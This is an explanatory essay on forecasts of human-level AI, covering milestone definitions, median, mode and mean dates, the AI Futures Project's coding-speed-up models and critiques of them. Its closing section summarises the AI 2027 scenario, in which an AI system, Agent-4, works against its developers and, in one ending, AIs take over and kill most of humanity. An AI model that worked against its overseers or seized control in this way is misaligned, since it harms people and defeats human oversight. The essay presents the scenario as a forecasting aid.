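# Median dates and central scenarios in forecasts of human-level AI

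## What is being dated and which number gets quoted

Forecasts of human-level AI estimate when artificial intelligence will match people at most or all tasks. AI researchers, heads of AI companies, professional forecasters and small research groups publish them, mostly as a year, and the years vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which found an even chance of human-level AI by 2047 on one definition and by 2116 on another. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2033 as of February 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately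 slows development.

Part of that spread is real disagreement about how AI will develop. The rest comes from two choices that often go unstated: which event the forecaster has in mind, and which number the forecaster picks to stand for a whole range of possible dates. Because of those choices one person can give several years in reply to the same question and be truthful every time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked at OpenAI and later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, published a forecast in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord goes through it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). The likeliest single year was 2028. The chance of arrival reached 50% in 2030. The range that left out only the earliest and the latest tenth of the probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo could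 have answered "2028", "2030" or "any time from next year to the 2050s" without contradicting himself. (He has since moved to earlier dates, as one of Lifland's co-authors.)

### The events behind the word

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common name for what these forecasts try to date. "Human-level AI" is a looser label for the same thing, and neither term has a fixed meaning. Kokotajlo's group has largely dropped the term AGI, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a series of narrower milestones instead.

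The first of them, the Automated Coder, covers only programming. An AI meets this definition if a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher is defined by a similar test for research, in which a company would rather keep the AI and lose all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, and it is the milestone in the Kokotajlo forecast above. The choice of milestone changes the date even when the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. At the end of December 2025, Eli Lifland, another member of the group, gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2032. A few weeks later, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI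 2027* gave Lifland's median date for TED-AI as January 2035.

Surveys tend to use wider definitions. Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is a qualification, such as jury service. Both include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine counts once it could do the job, even if no employer uses it.

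HLMI is stricter than TED-AI in some ways and laxer in others. It includes physical work, such as wiring a new house, and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better than human workers. But it compares them with workers in general, whereas TED-AI has to match the top experts in each field. AI could therefore match the best people in every office profession while HLMI remained years away because robots were still clumsy or expensive. FAOL seems to describe the same milestone as HLMI in different words, since occupations consist of tasks, but respondents dated it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap and suspect it may be an effect of wording.

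Even the same abbreviation can refer to two different events. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which HLMI stood for *human*-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition doesn't require machines to do the hardest tenth of tasks, and it leaves out cost. A forecaster who expects the last tenth to take another twenty years would give dates twenty years apart for "HLMI", depending on which survey they answered.

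Metaculus has a four-part test for AGI, which 80,000 Hours considers both too strict and too loose. The test requires general robotic ability, which lags behind the rest of the field, so AI could take over remote jobs well before passing. But it doesn't cover long projects or new scientific insight, so AI could also pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects on the world. Ord uses the term to mean, roughly, AI that could take over from humanity if its aims went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. An older definition, from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, required an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Under such definitions, the date depends on how people use AI as well as on what AI can do. Some people who talk about "timelines" mean the time until a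 later event. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), lists several such events, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone.

A forecast also depends on conditions, which may be unstated. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that science continues without major disruption, but gave no such instruction for FAOL. In August 2026 AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear on a similar point. Its documents implied that its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed that governments would not. It now forecasts on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates will seem too early to anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely.

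### A threshold with no sharp edge

Even a careful definition of AGI leaves a boundary that nobody can locate exactly. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to the clear air above it. Hikers far below can see the cloud and talk about what it will be like to be inside it and then above it. As they climb, a faint haze gradually thickens until they can see only a few metres, and later it thins again. No single step takes them into the cloud, but at some stage they are in it and later they are above it, so it made sense to bring ropes. The two concepts are useful for planning from a distance but work poorly once the transition is under way.

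Some people think AGI already exists. In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that existing large language models count as AGI by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they reason that we credit individual people with general intelligence although no one knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so we cannot require perfection or universal mastery from a machine. They also reject requiring a humanlike brain, a working body or abilities beyond any person's. They grade the evidence as we might for a human, from ordinary conversation and literacy, through olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, to revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the leading models had met every standard except the last, which few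 humans meet either. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but accepts that the question is open.

Someone who accepts Chen and colleagues' view that AGI has already arrived and someone who answers "2047" to the HLMI question may agree completely about what current systems can and cannot do. Their dates differ because they use different thresholds for human-level AI, and no further evidence about AI would reconcile the dates.

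Reasonable judges might disagree by three years about when human-level AI arrived. That would hardly matter for a forecast of around 2060, but it could decide whether a forecast of 2028 was right. Milestones like the Automated Coder only partly solve this problem. The test is whether a company would rather dismiss its engineers than give up AI, and since no company has to make that choice, outsiders will have to infer the answer.

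### One forecast, several numbers

In forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the dates when human-level AI might arrive, and it may include some probability that it never does. To estimate each survey respondent's timeline, Grace and colleagues asked for three pairs of a year and a probability and fitted a smooth curve to them. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of arrival.

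The probability curves are usually lopsided, with an early peak and a tail that lasts for decades, because arrival cannot come earlier than today but could be delayed indefinitely. AI Futures Project reports that Lifland's December 2025 forecast for an Automated Coder gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085.

When a forecast's probability curve is lopsided, its median, mode and mean fall on different dates. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The modal date, or mode, is the most likely year. The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability. The 80% interval runs from the date by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival to the date by which the chance is 90%.

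An invented case shows how far apart they can get. Suppose a forecaster believes that the time remaining until human-level AI follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve. Let the median *m* be 10 years and the spread σ (the standard deviation of the logarithm) be 1. Then:

- mode = *m* × e^(−σ²) = 10 ÷ 2.718, or about 3.7 years
- mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2) = 10 × 1.649, or about 16.5 years
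- 80% interval = *m* × e^(±1.28σ), or about 2.8 to 36 years

Counting from the start of 2027, the forecaster can summarise the same forecast as 2030 (the mode), 2037 (the median) or 2043 (the mean). The mode is the figure most likely to mislead when a newspaper quotes it. On a logarithmic scale, where the forecast is a bell curve, the mode sits one standard deviation below the centre, so the forecaster gives human-level AI only a 16% chance of arriving by then.

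The median minimises the expected absolute error, so it is the right guess for anyone who wants to miss by as few years as possible on average. Moving a guess one year later adds a year of error if AI arrives before the original date and removes a year if it arrives after the new one, and the two effects balance only when half the probability lies on each side. The mode suits a bet on one calendar year in which a near miss pays nothing, though in this example even the most likely twelve months hold less than 7% of the probability.

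The mean is used to estimate totals. A ministry that pays a million pounds a year until human-level AI arrives should expect to pay 16.5 million, even though there is a 69% chance that it will pay less, because a small chance of a very long wait raises the mean. The 80% interval gives a range of dates to show how unsure the forecaster is, with a one in five chance that the true date falls outside it.

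If the forecaster adds a 20% chance that human-level AI never arrives and changes nothing else, only 80% of the probability remains for actual dates. The chance of arrival then reaches 50% once 62.5% of that remainder has accumulated, so the median moves later, to about 13.75 years. The mean becomes undefined because "never" can't be averaged with a number of years. The 80% interval no longer has an upper end because the chance of arrival never reaches 90%.

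| Summary | Arrival certain | 20% chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 years | about 13.75 years |
| Mode (among dates) | 3.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Mean | 16.5 years | undefined |
| 80% interval | 2.8 to 36 years | 3.2 years to no upper limit |
| Chance of arrival before the mode | 16% | 13% |

The mode does not change. A forecaster who quotes only the most likely year can come to doubt that human-level AI will ever exist and still quote the same year, even though "never" is by then much more likely than any single year. The median gets later as "never" becomes more likely, and once "never" passes 50% there is no median date. Some people avoid the problem with the mean by averaging only over the cases where AI arrives, which gives the same 16.5 years as before and leaves out the 20% chance that it never does.

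Published dates often come without any of these labels. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports an estimate of 2028 or 2029, made in October 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The estimate has no probability attached, so it might be a median or a mode. The "could" in the headline would also fit a date with a one-in-ten chance.

### The median of many runs and the mainline

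Some forecasters get their dates from a mathematical model of AI progress, with parameters whose true values are unknown, such as how fast computing power grows. The forecaster can draw values at random from the plausible range of each parameter, run the model many times and take the median of the resulting dates. Or the forecaster can set every parameter to its own median value and run the model once. The single run can give a different year, which is another number people mistake for the median.

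To see why, suppose the invented forecaster thinks human-level AI needs two independent advances, each with the same lognormal waiting time and a median of 10 years. One run with both waits at their medians gives 10 years. But the chance that both advances have come by year 10 is only a quarter, and the median over many runs is about 17 years. If either advance alone is enough, the single run still gives 10 years, but the median over many runs falls to just under 6. The gap can be small in practice. One of the simpler models that Lifland and colleagues used in November 2026 gives July or September 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the parameters. AI Futures Project notes that at other times the difference is significant.

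Around the start of 2026, several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back the expected date. According to AI Futures Project, they had confused two kinds of estimate by comparing the group's old modal year, 2027, with a single run of a new model at median parameters, and the parameters shown were Lifland's, whose dates are later than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

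Unlike the median of many runs, the single run is one connected story in which each year's progress leads to the next, so AI Futures Project works through it when explaining why two of its models disagree. Forecasters call this kind of story a "mainline", or central scenario. It is a detailed course of events that the forecaster treats as the best single guess, while expecting reality to depart from it. A mainline need not end at the median date. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented the scenario in *AI 2027* as a best guess and set it in their modal year, with their medians somewhat later.

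The word also means more than "this could happen". Mowshowitz worries that some people, after the forecasts of November 2026, have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario rather than one possibility. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and thinks this rules out any plan that needs more time, as well as any plan that fails if none arrives that year.

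## The case for stating a median

Mowshowitz gives no median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but readers can infer one from two remarks. Mowshowitz puts 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed AI down and companies still had nothing close to such a system by the end of 2028. Together, these remarks imply a median in 2028.

People also draw inferences like this from what forecasters do. If a well-known forecaster drops out of a doctorate or starts a thirty-year pension plan, someone will treat the decision as a prediction. If the forecaster states a median, people don't have to guess, and the forecaster can say which event the date refers to. Ord objects that most people hear a named year as a deadline, but a forecaster who attached "50%" to the year can at least correct them.

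A median can also be stated when there is a small chance that human-level AI never arrives, while a finite mean cannot. A 1% chance would move the invented forecaster's median only from 10 years to about 10.1.

A forecaster who gives a median date for a milestone would take either side of an even bet on whether it arrives by then, so two forecasters' medians for the same milestone show how they would bet against each other. Comparing dates for different milestones can mislead. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a debate between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so they appear to disagree by 13 years. But they also estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) would produce AIs more competent than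 any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, and they agreed that the difference was not huge.

Those two numbers also determine how strongly the result will favour one forecaster over the other. If 2029 begins without such an explosion, the evidence will favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1, because Erdil gave that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo gave it less than 50%. If the explosion happens, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1. Neither result would be enough to establish who is the better forecaster.

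Scoring works better over many forecasts, because about half of the events should come before their median dates and half after. If seventeen out of twenty came late, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation. A good forecaster would see seventeen or more come late only about once in 780 sets of twenty, assuming the events are independent, which AI milestones seldom are. A forecaster who is scored by the number of years missed also has no reason to state a date other than their true median, because the median gives the smallest expected error.

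In March 2025, Benjamin Todd wrote an article about the chance of AGI by 2030. He gave numbers for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, so he could later check how accurate they were. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that the numbers were too low. If he had predicted only that AI would "advance rapidly", the prediction would have looked correct.

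### Working out a date from a coding speed-up

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) show how a forecaster can produce a median date for the Automated Coder. They start with a simple model that needs three numbers. The first is the current coding "uplift", meaning how many times faster software engineers at the leading AI companies work because they have AI. The second is the uplift that would correspond to an Automated Coder, and the third is the rate of growth.

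A speed-up of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. The authors therefore subtract 1, which leaves only AI's contribution, and assume that this remainder doubles at regular intervals:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 now, a speed-up of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The speed-up minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, the doublings take about 21 months, and counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028.

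All three numbers are uncertain. For the current speed-up, Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. That is the low end of the 1.04 to 1.2 range found in a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher.

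The growth rate comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Subtracting 1, which represents no speed-up, leaves a gain that grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the second survey followed Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model well above the company's long-run trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, though a constant exaggeration would affect the level more than the growth.

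Changing one of Kokotajlo's numbers at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the inputs | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None (2 now, 20 needed, doubling in 5 months) | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speed-up now is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up now is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Speed-up now is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Speed-up needed is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

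The threshold has little effect on the forecast date, even though it sounds like the most speculative assumption, because the date depends on the threshold's logarithm. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The current speedup from AI matters more, since nobody knows whether AI now makes programmers 20% faster or twice as fast, and that difference alone shifts the date by a year.

### Three methods and an adjustment

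The authors' full model also lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more kinds of coding task, and it includes the growth of computing power and the effect of AI on AI research. They anchor it to current evidence in three ways.

The first anchor is the coding speed-up, which the forecasters trust most. The second is METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons are easier to measure than speed-ups, but it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, was so impressive. The third anchor is the yearly revenue of the leading AI company.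 Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and the index now rises by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, so they assume revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

Each author weights the three methods and combines the results. Kokotajlo guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, yet his three dates came out almost the same, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than agreement between three separate studies, because all three methods use the same model of computing power and research, and one person chose the inputs. The authors concede that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

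Then they adjust the results by judgement. Kokotajlo moved the date one month earlier, because events have run at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, and at that pace an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Lifland moved it later, to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had done the same with the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone when his own median was 2030. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident and lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. In August they published medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's distribution was by far the widest, with a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

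These dates were outdated within three months. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's August inputs, the boldest of the three sets, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

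The authors responded by discarding every run of the model that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The February date deserves the least trust, since it comes from a small share of the runs of a model that had just failed a test. But because the August forecast included probabilities, its authors could see how badly it had failed and had to explain why.

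### Dates on the condition that nobody slows down

All of these dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The authors chose this condition because they think readers learn more from a forecast of what is technically possible than from one that also includes guesses about how governments will act.

Conditional forecasts also avoid a problem for anyone who publishes a forecast as a warning. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause. If the companies did, an unconditional forecast of 2027 would fail because people had listened to it. A forecast conditional on the race taking place would not fail, because it makes no prediction for that case.

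Readers who want an unconditional forecast have to account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown themselves. Someone might accept Kokotajlo's August median but see a 30% chance that governments or companies slow AI down enough to prevent an Automated Coder by November 2027. For them, the chance of arrival by then falls from 50% to 35%, and the median moves later. The condition also gives the forecaster a possible excuse for a miss. The November update excludes a "substantial deliberate slowdown", and people could argue about whether a company holding back a model for six months of safety tests counted as one.

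### The medians as of late 2026

Some of the best-known dates are not medians. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes the podcaster as saying that by 2030 AIs will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Someone who expects this by 2030 presumably gives it more than a 50% chance, so Patel's median should be 2030 or earlier, possibly much earlier. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* quotes Patel as saying that AIs as good as the best humans at AI research are a couple of years away and "possibly only a couple of months".

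| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Stated | Median? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 | August 2026 | Yes, if nobody slows AI down |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 | August 2026 | Yes, on the same condition |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | November 2026 | Yes, on the same condition |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | November 2026 | No, "likely" in that year |
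| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 | November 2026 | No, an expectation |
| Metaculus users | AGI, by a four-part test that includes robotics | 2033 | February 2026 | Yes, pooled |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | 2026 | Yes |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | November 2026 | Yes |

Lifland's two rows show how quickly forecasts in such a table become outdated. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder, yet Lifland now expects it about three years earlier than his August forecast for the Automated Coder. The Metaculus figure, which comes from 80,000 Hours, is even older and predates METR's report on Anthropic. The rows also cover different milestones, so their order doesn't rank the forecasters from optimistic to sceptical. Erdil's milestone presumably includes physical work, which requires building robots, while Kokotajlo's covers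 only programming.

### Making a prediction testable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. The forecast gave a date and a milestone but would have been hard to score. Greenblatt tried to make it easier to score in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* in the autumn of 2025.

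The prediction didn't specify what powerful AI would be able to do, so Greenblatt inferred this from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Such AI could do virtually all AI research without human help, nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Greenblatt also set a deadline, so the prediction fails if AI obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027.

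Anthropic hadn't attached a probability to its prediction either. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, while "could", which the company and Amodei also used, suggests nearer 25%. Greenblatt interpreted the wording as about 50%, and he himself gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true.

Greenblatt also set milestones that could be checked before 2027. They come from compressing the events of *AI 2027* into 60% of the time. On that schedule, AI would speed up Anthropic's research engineers by a factor of almost 3 by June 2026 and about 5 by September, and would take over their work in December. The June prediction is hard to score because estimates of the speed-up differ. Anthropic's staff had already reported a factor of 4 in April, which was ahead of schedule, but Kokotajlo's estimate in August was only 2. To get a clear result, a forecaster has to specify how each milestone will be measured.

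Greenblatt's sketch also had AIs completing massive, easy-to-check programming projects in October or November 2026. In a later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt accepted that AIs could often do this and moved towards expecting faster progress. The intermediate predictions were useful because they changed the views of the person who doubted the final one.

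A prediction can be easy to score but uninformative. Amodei also forecast that AI would write 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. Greenblatt thinks this hadn't come true, and that the share of code written by AI was the wrong measure. AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers kept, yet they reported working only 20 to 40% faster.

A bare "AGI 2027" is worse than either a median date or a central scenario. Chen and colleagues could mark it correct today, while someone using the Metaculus test could mark it wrong for years because robots are still clumsy. Even if everyone agreed that the forecast had failed, they couldn't tell whether the forecaster had been overconfident or unlucky, because it included no probability.

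### Dates that depend on the model

A median from a model depends on the model's assumptions, and a date as precise as "November 2027" can hide how much those assumptions matter. The most thorough criticism of this kind came in 2025, when a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code behind the *AI 2027* timelines.

That model gave roughly 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

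4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

On this curve, AI can handle tasks of any length within four years, whatever its starting horizon. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The model also used a fixed value for the 10% figure, with no allowance for uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

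Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty, dropped one of their arguments for the curve and promised to explain their choices better, but they kept the curve itself. They argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so later doublings should come faster. Where data run out, a forecaster has to use judgement, and they thought their model was the least bad one available. They said that without the curve, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though the probability would still be above 10%. At first they expected the criticism to leave their median roughly unchanged, but Lifland later added that the corrections might move it significantly.

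titotal has the stronger argument about the curve. Being "least bad" is a reason to publish a model, but it doesn't justify much faith in its dates. By August 2026 the forecasters themselves listed disagreement about accelerating time horizons among the "huge weaknesses" of that method, and they now give more weight to coding speed-ups, where acceleration matters less. The exchange still supports publishing a median with the calculations behind it. Someone who says "2027" on instinct also relies on assumptions about how fast progress will accelerate, but critics can't check those assumptions for mistakes because they are unstated.

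The new inputs have critics too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the forecasts with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would imply. This is evidence against forecasts that rest on time horizons, but it bears less directly on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which has released less data of this kind. Outsiders can't fully check that estimate, though, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

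### Forecasters who defer to one another

Published medians also influence other forecasters' medians. Kokotajlo's evidence pointed to a doubling time of about 3.5 months for the coding speed-up, but he used 5 months, partly out of respect for the judgement of Lifland and Greenblatt. In the simple model, that choice moves the arrival of the Automated Coder from November 2027 to May 2028. The group also gives a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expect automated research sooner than it does. It reasons that if nobody at those companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

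Each forecaster has good reason to take other forecasts into account, since other informed people may know something. But a reader who treats the resulting forecasts as independent will overestimate their combined reliability. Suppose ten forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their average is then only about as reliable as the average of 1.8 independent forecasters (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)). Some forecasts also overlap because the same people contribute to them. For example, 80,000 Hours lists Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a very strong record, as one of its five groups of experts, and notes that Lifland is one of the team's leaders.

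Forecasters can also agree because they have seen the same evidence. Several moved to earlier dates after METR's report in November, which looks much like copying to an outsider. Mowshowitz complains that they should have moved months before, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the acceleration.

One remedy is for forecasters to publish the view they held before adjusting for anyone else's. A commenter on Ord's essay, who gave even odds of fully automated AI research within five years, usually states probabilities close to this unadjusted view to avoid "deference cascades". Publishing the inputs to a forecast also helps. Kokotajlo said whose opinions had persuaded him to lengthen the doubling time, so anyone who thinks he deferred too much can redo the calculation with his earlier figure of 3.5 months.

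## The case for writing out one central scenario

Anyone can redo Kokotajlo's calculation with a shorter doubling time and get an earlier month for the Automated Coder, but the calculation doesn't show what happens before then, such as which work AI takes over first or how governments react. A central scenario has to cover these events because its writer must decide what causes the changes from one year to the next.

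In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote out a central scenario more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, then took it as given and wrote 2023, continuing year by year to 2026. He argued that most stories about the future start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas in reality nobody knows the ending in advance. The work was humbling, because several times he found a development implausible but couldn't think of anything more plausible, and moved on.

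He foresaw AI that reasons in writing before it answers, US limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander, who later worked with him, lists some misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and the flood of AI propaganda he predicted didn't come.

The essay also shows how a scenario can reveal consequences that readers would otherwise overlook. Kokotajlo's median was then about 2029, and in his unfinished draft of the next chapter AI took over in 2027. He suspects that many readers who thought AGI was more than twenty years away found the published chapters about right, without noticing what they implied. He challenged them to name an ability needed to speed up AI research that AI in his scenario didn't have, at least in a weak form, by 2026. Readers who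 disagree with the date 2029 can't discover from the date alone that they already accept most of the steps leading to it.

### What happens in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, by working forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapping the draft and starting again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

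The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which builds AIs mainly to speed up its own research. The main measure of progress is a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means OpenBrain improves its algorithms three times as fast as it would without AI.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | AI takes over routine coding |
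| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | China steals the model |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 | OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 | Staff find signs that it is working against them |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence (race ending) | – | AI far surpasses the best human at every mental task |

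Because of the theft in February, China is only about two months behind in the autumn, when OpenBrain's safety researchers ask to stop using Agent-4. Their evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, and the company's leaders fear that a pause would give China the lead. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide. In one ending, they race on, AIs gradually come to run both the US and China, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, they slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of AI, and humans survive.

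Critics can dispute any step in AI 2027 and work out what else would change if they are right. If China fails to steal Agent-2, for example, OpenBrain has a longer lead and can pause with less risk of being overtaken. Someone who thinks that AI research depends mostly on computing power might accept everything up to March 2027 and reject the rest. AI 2027 partly accepts this objection. Its 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up thirtyfold, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. This is mainly because experiments take computing power and extra coding helps less and less.

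Writing the story also exposed a problem that calculating a median date would not have. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland says he and his coauthors tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on making AI safe within two or three months, but they couldn't find one with believable politics.

### How the scenario got its year

When the group began drafting in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and mainly needed training in those. The group used its forecast of computing power directly in the story, but developed its formal model of timelines later and used it mostly as a check.

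By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided against it, because rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work without changing the implications. Most of them still thought 2027 was the most likely year or close to it. Kokotajlo says they would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible. They used his dates rather than an average of the group's because he led the project and the scenario was meant to represent his view.

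Alexander acknowledged at the launch that 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal year and wrote that it would be "annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast. In the scenario's first footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland also wrote that their medians were later and that the scenario showed "something like our mode".

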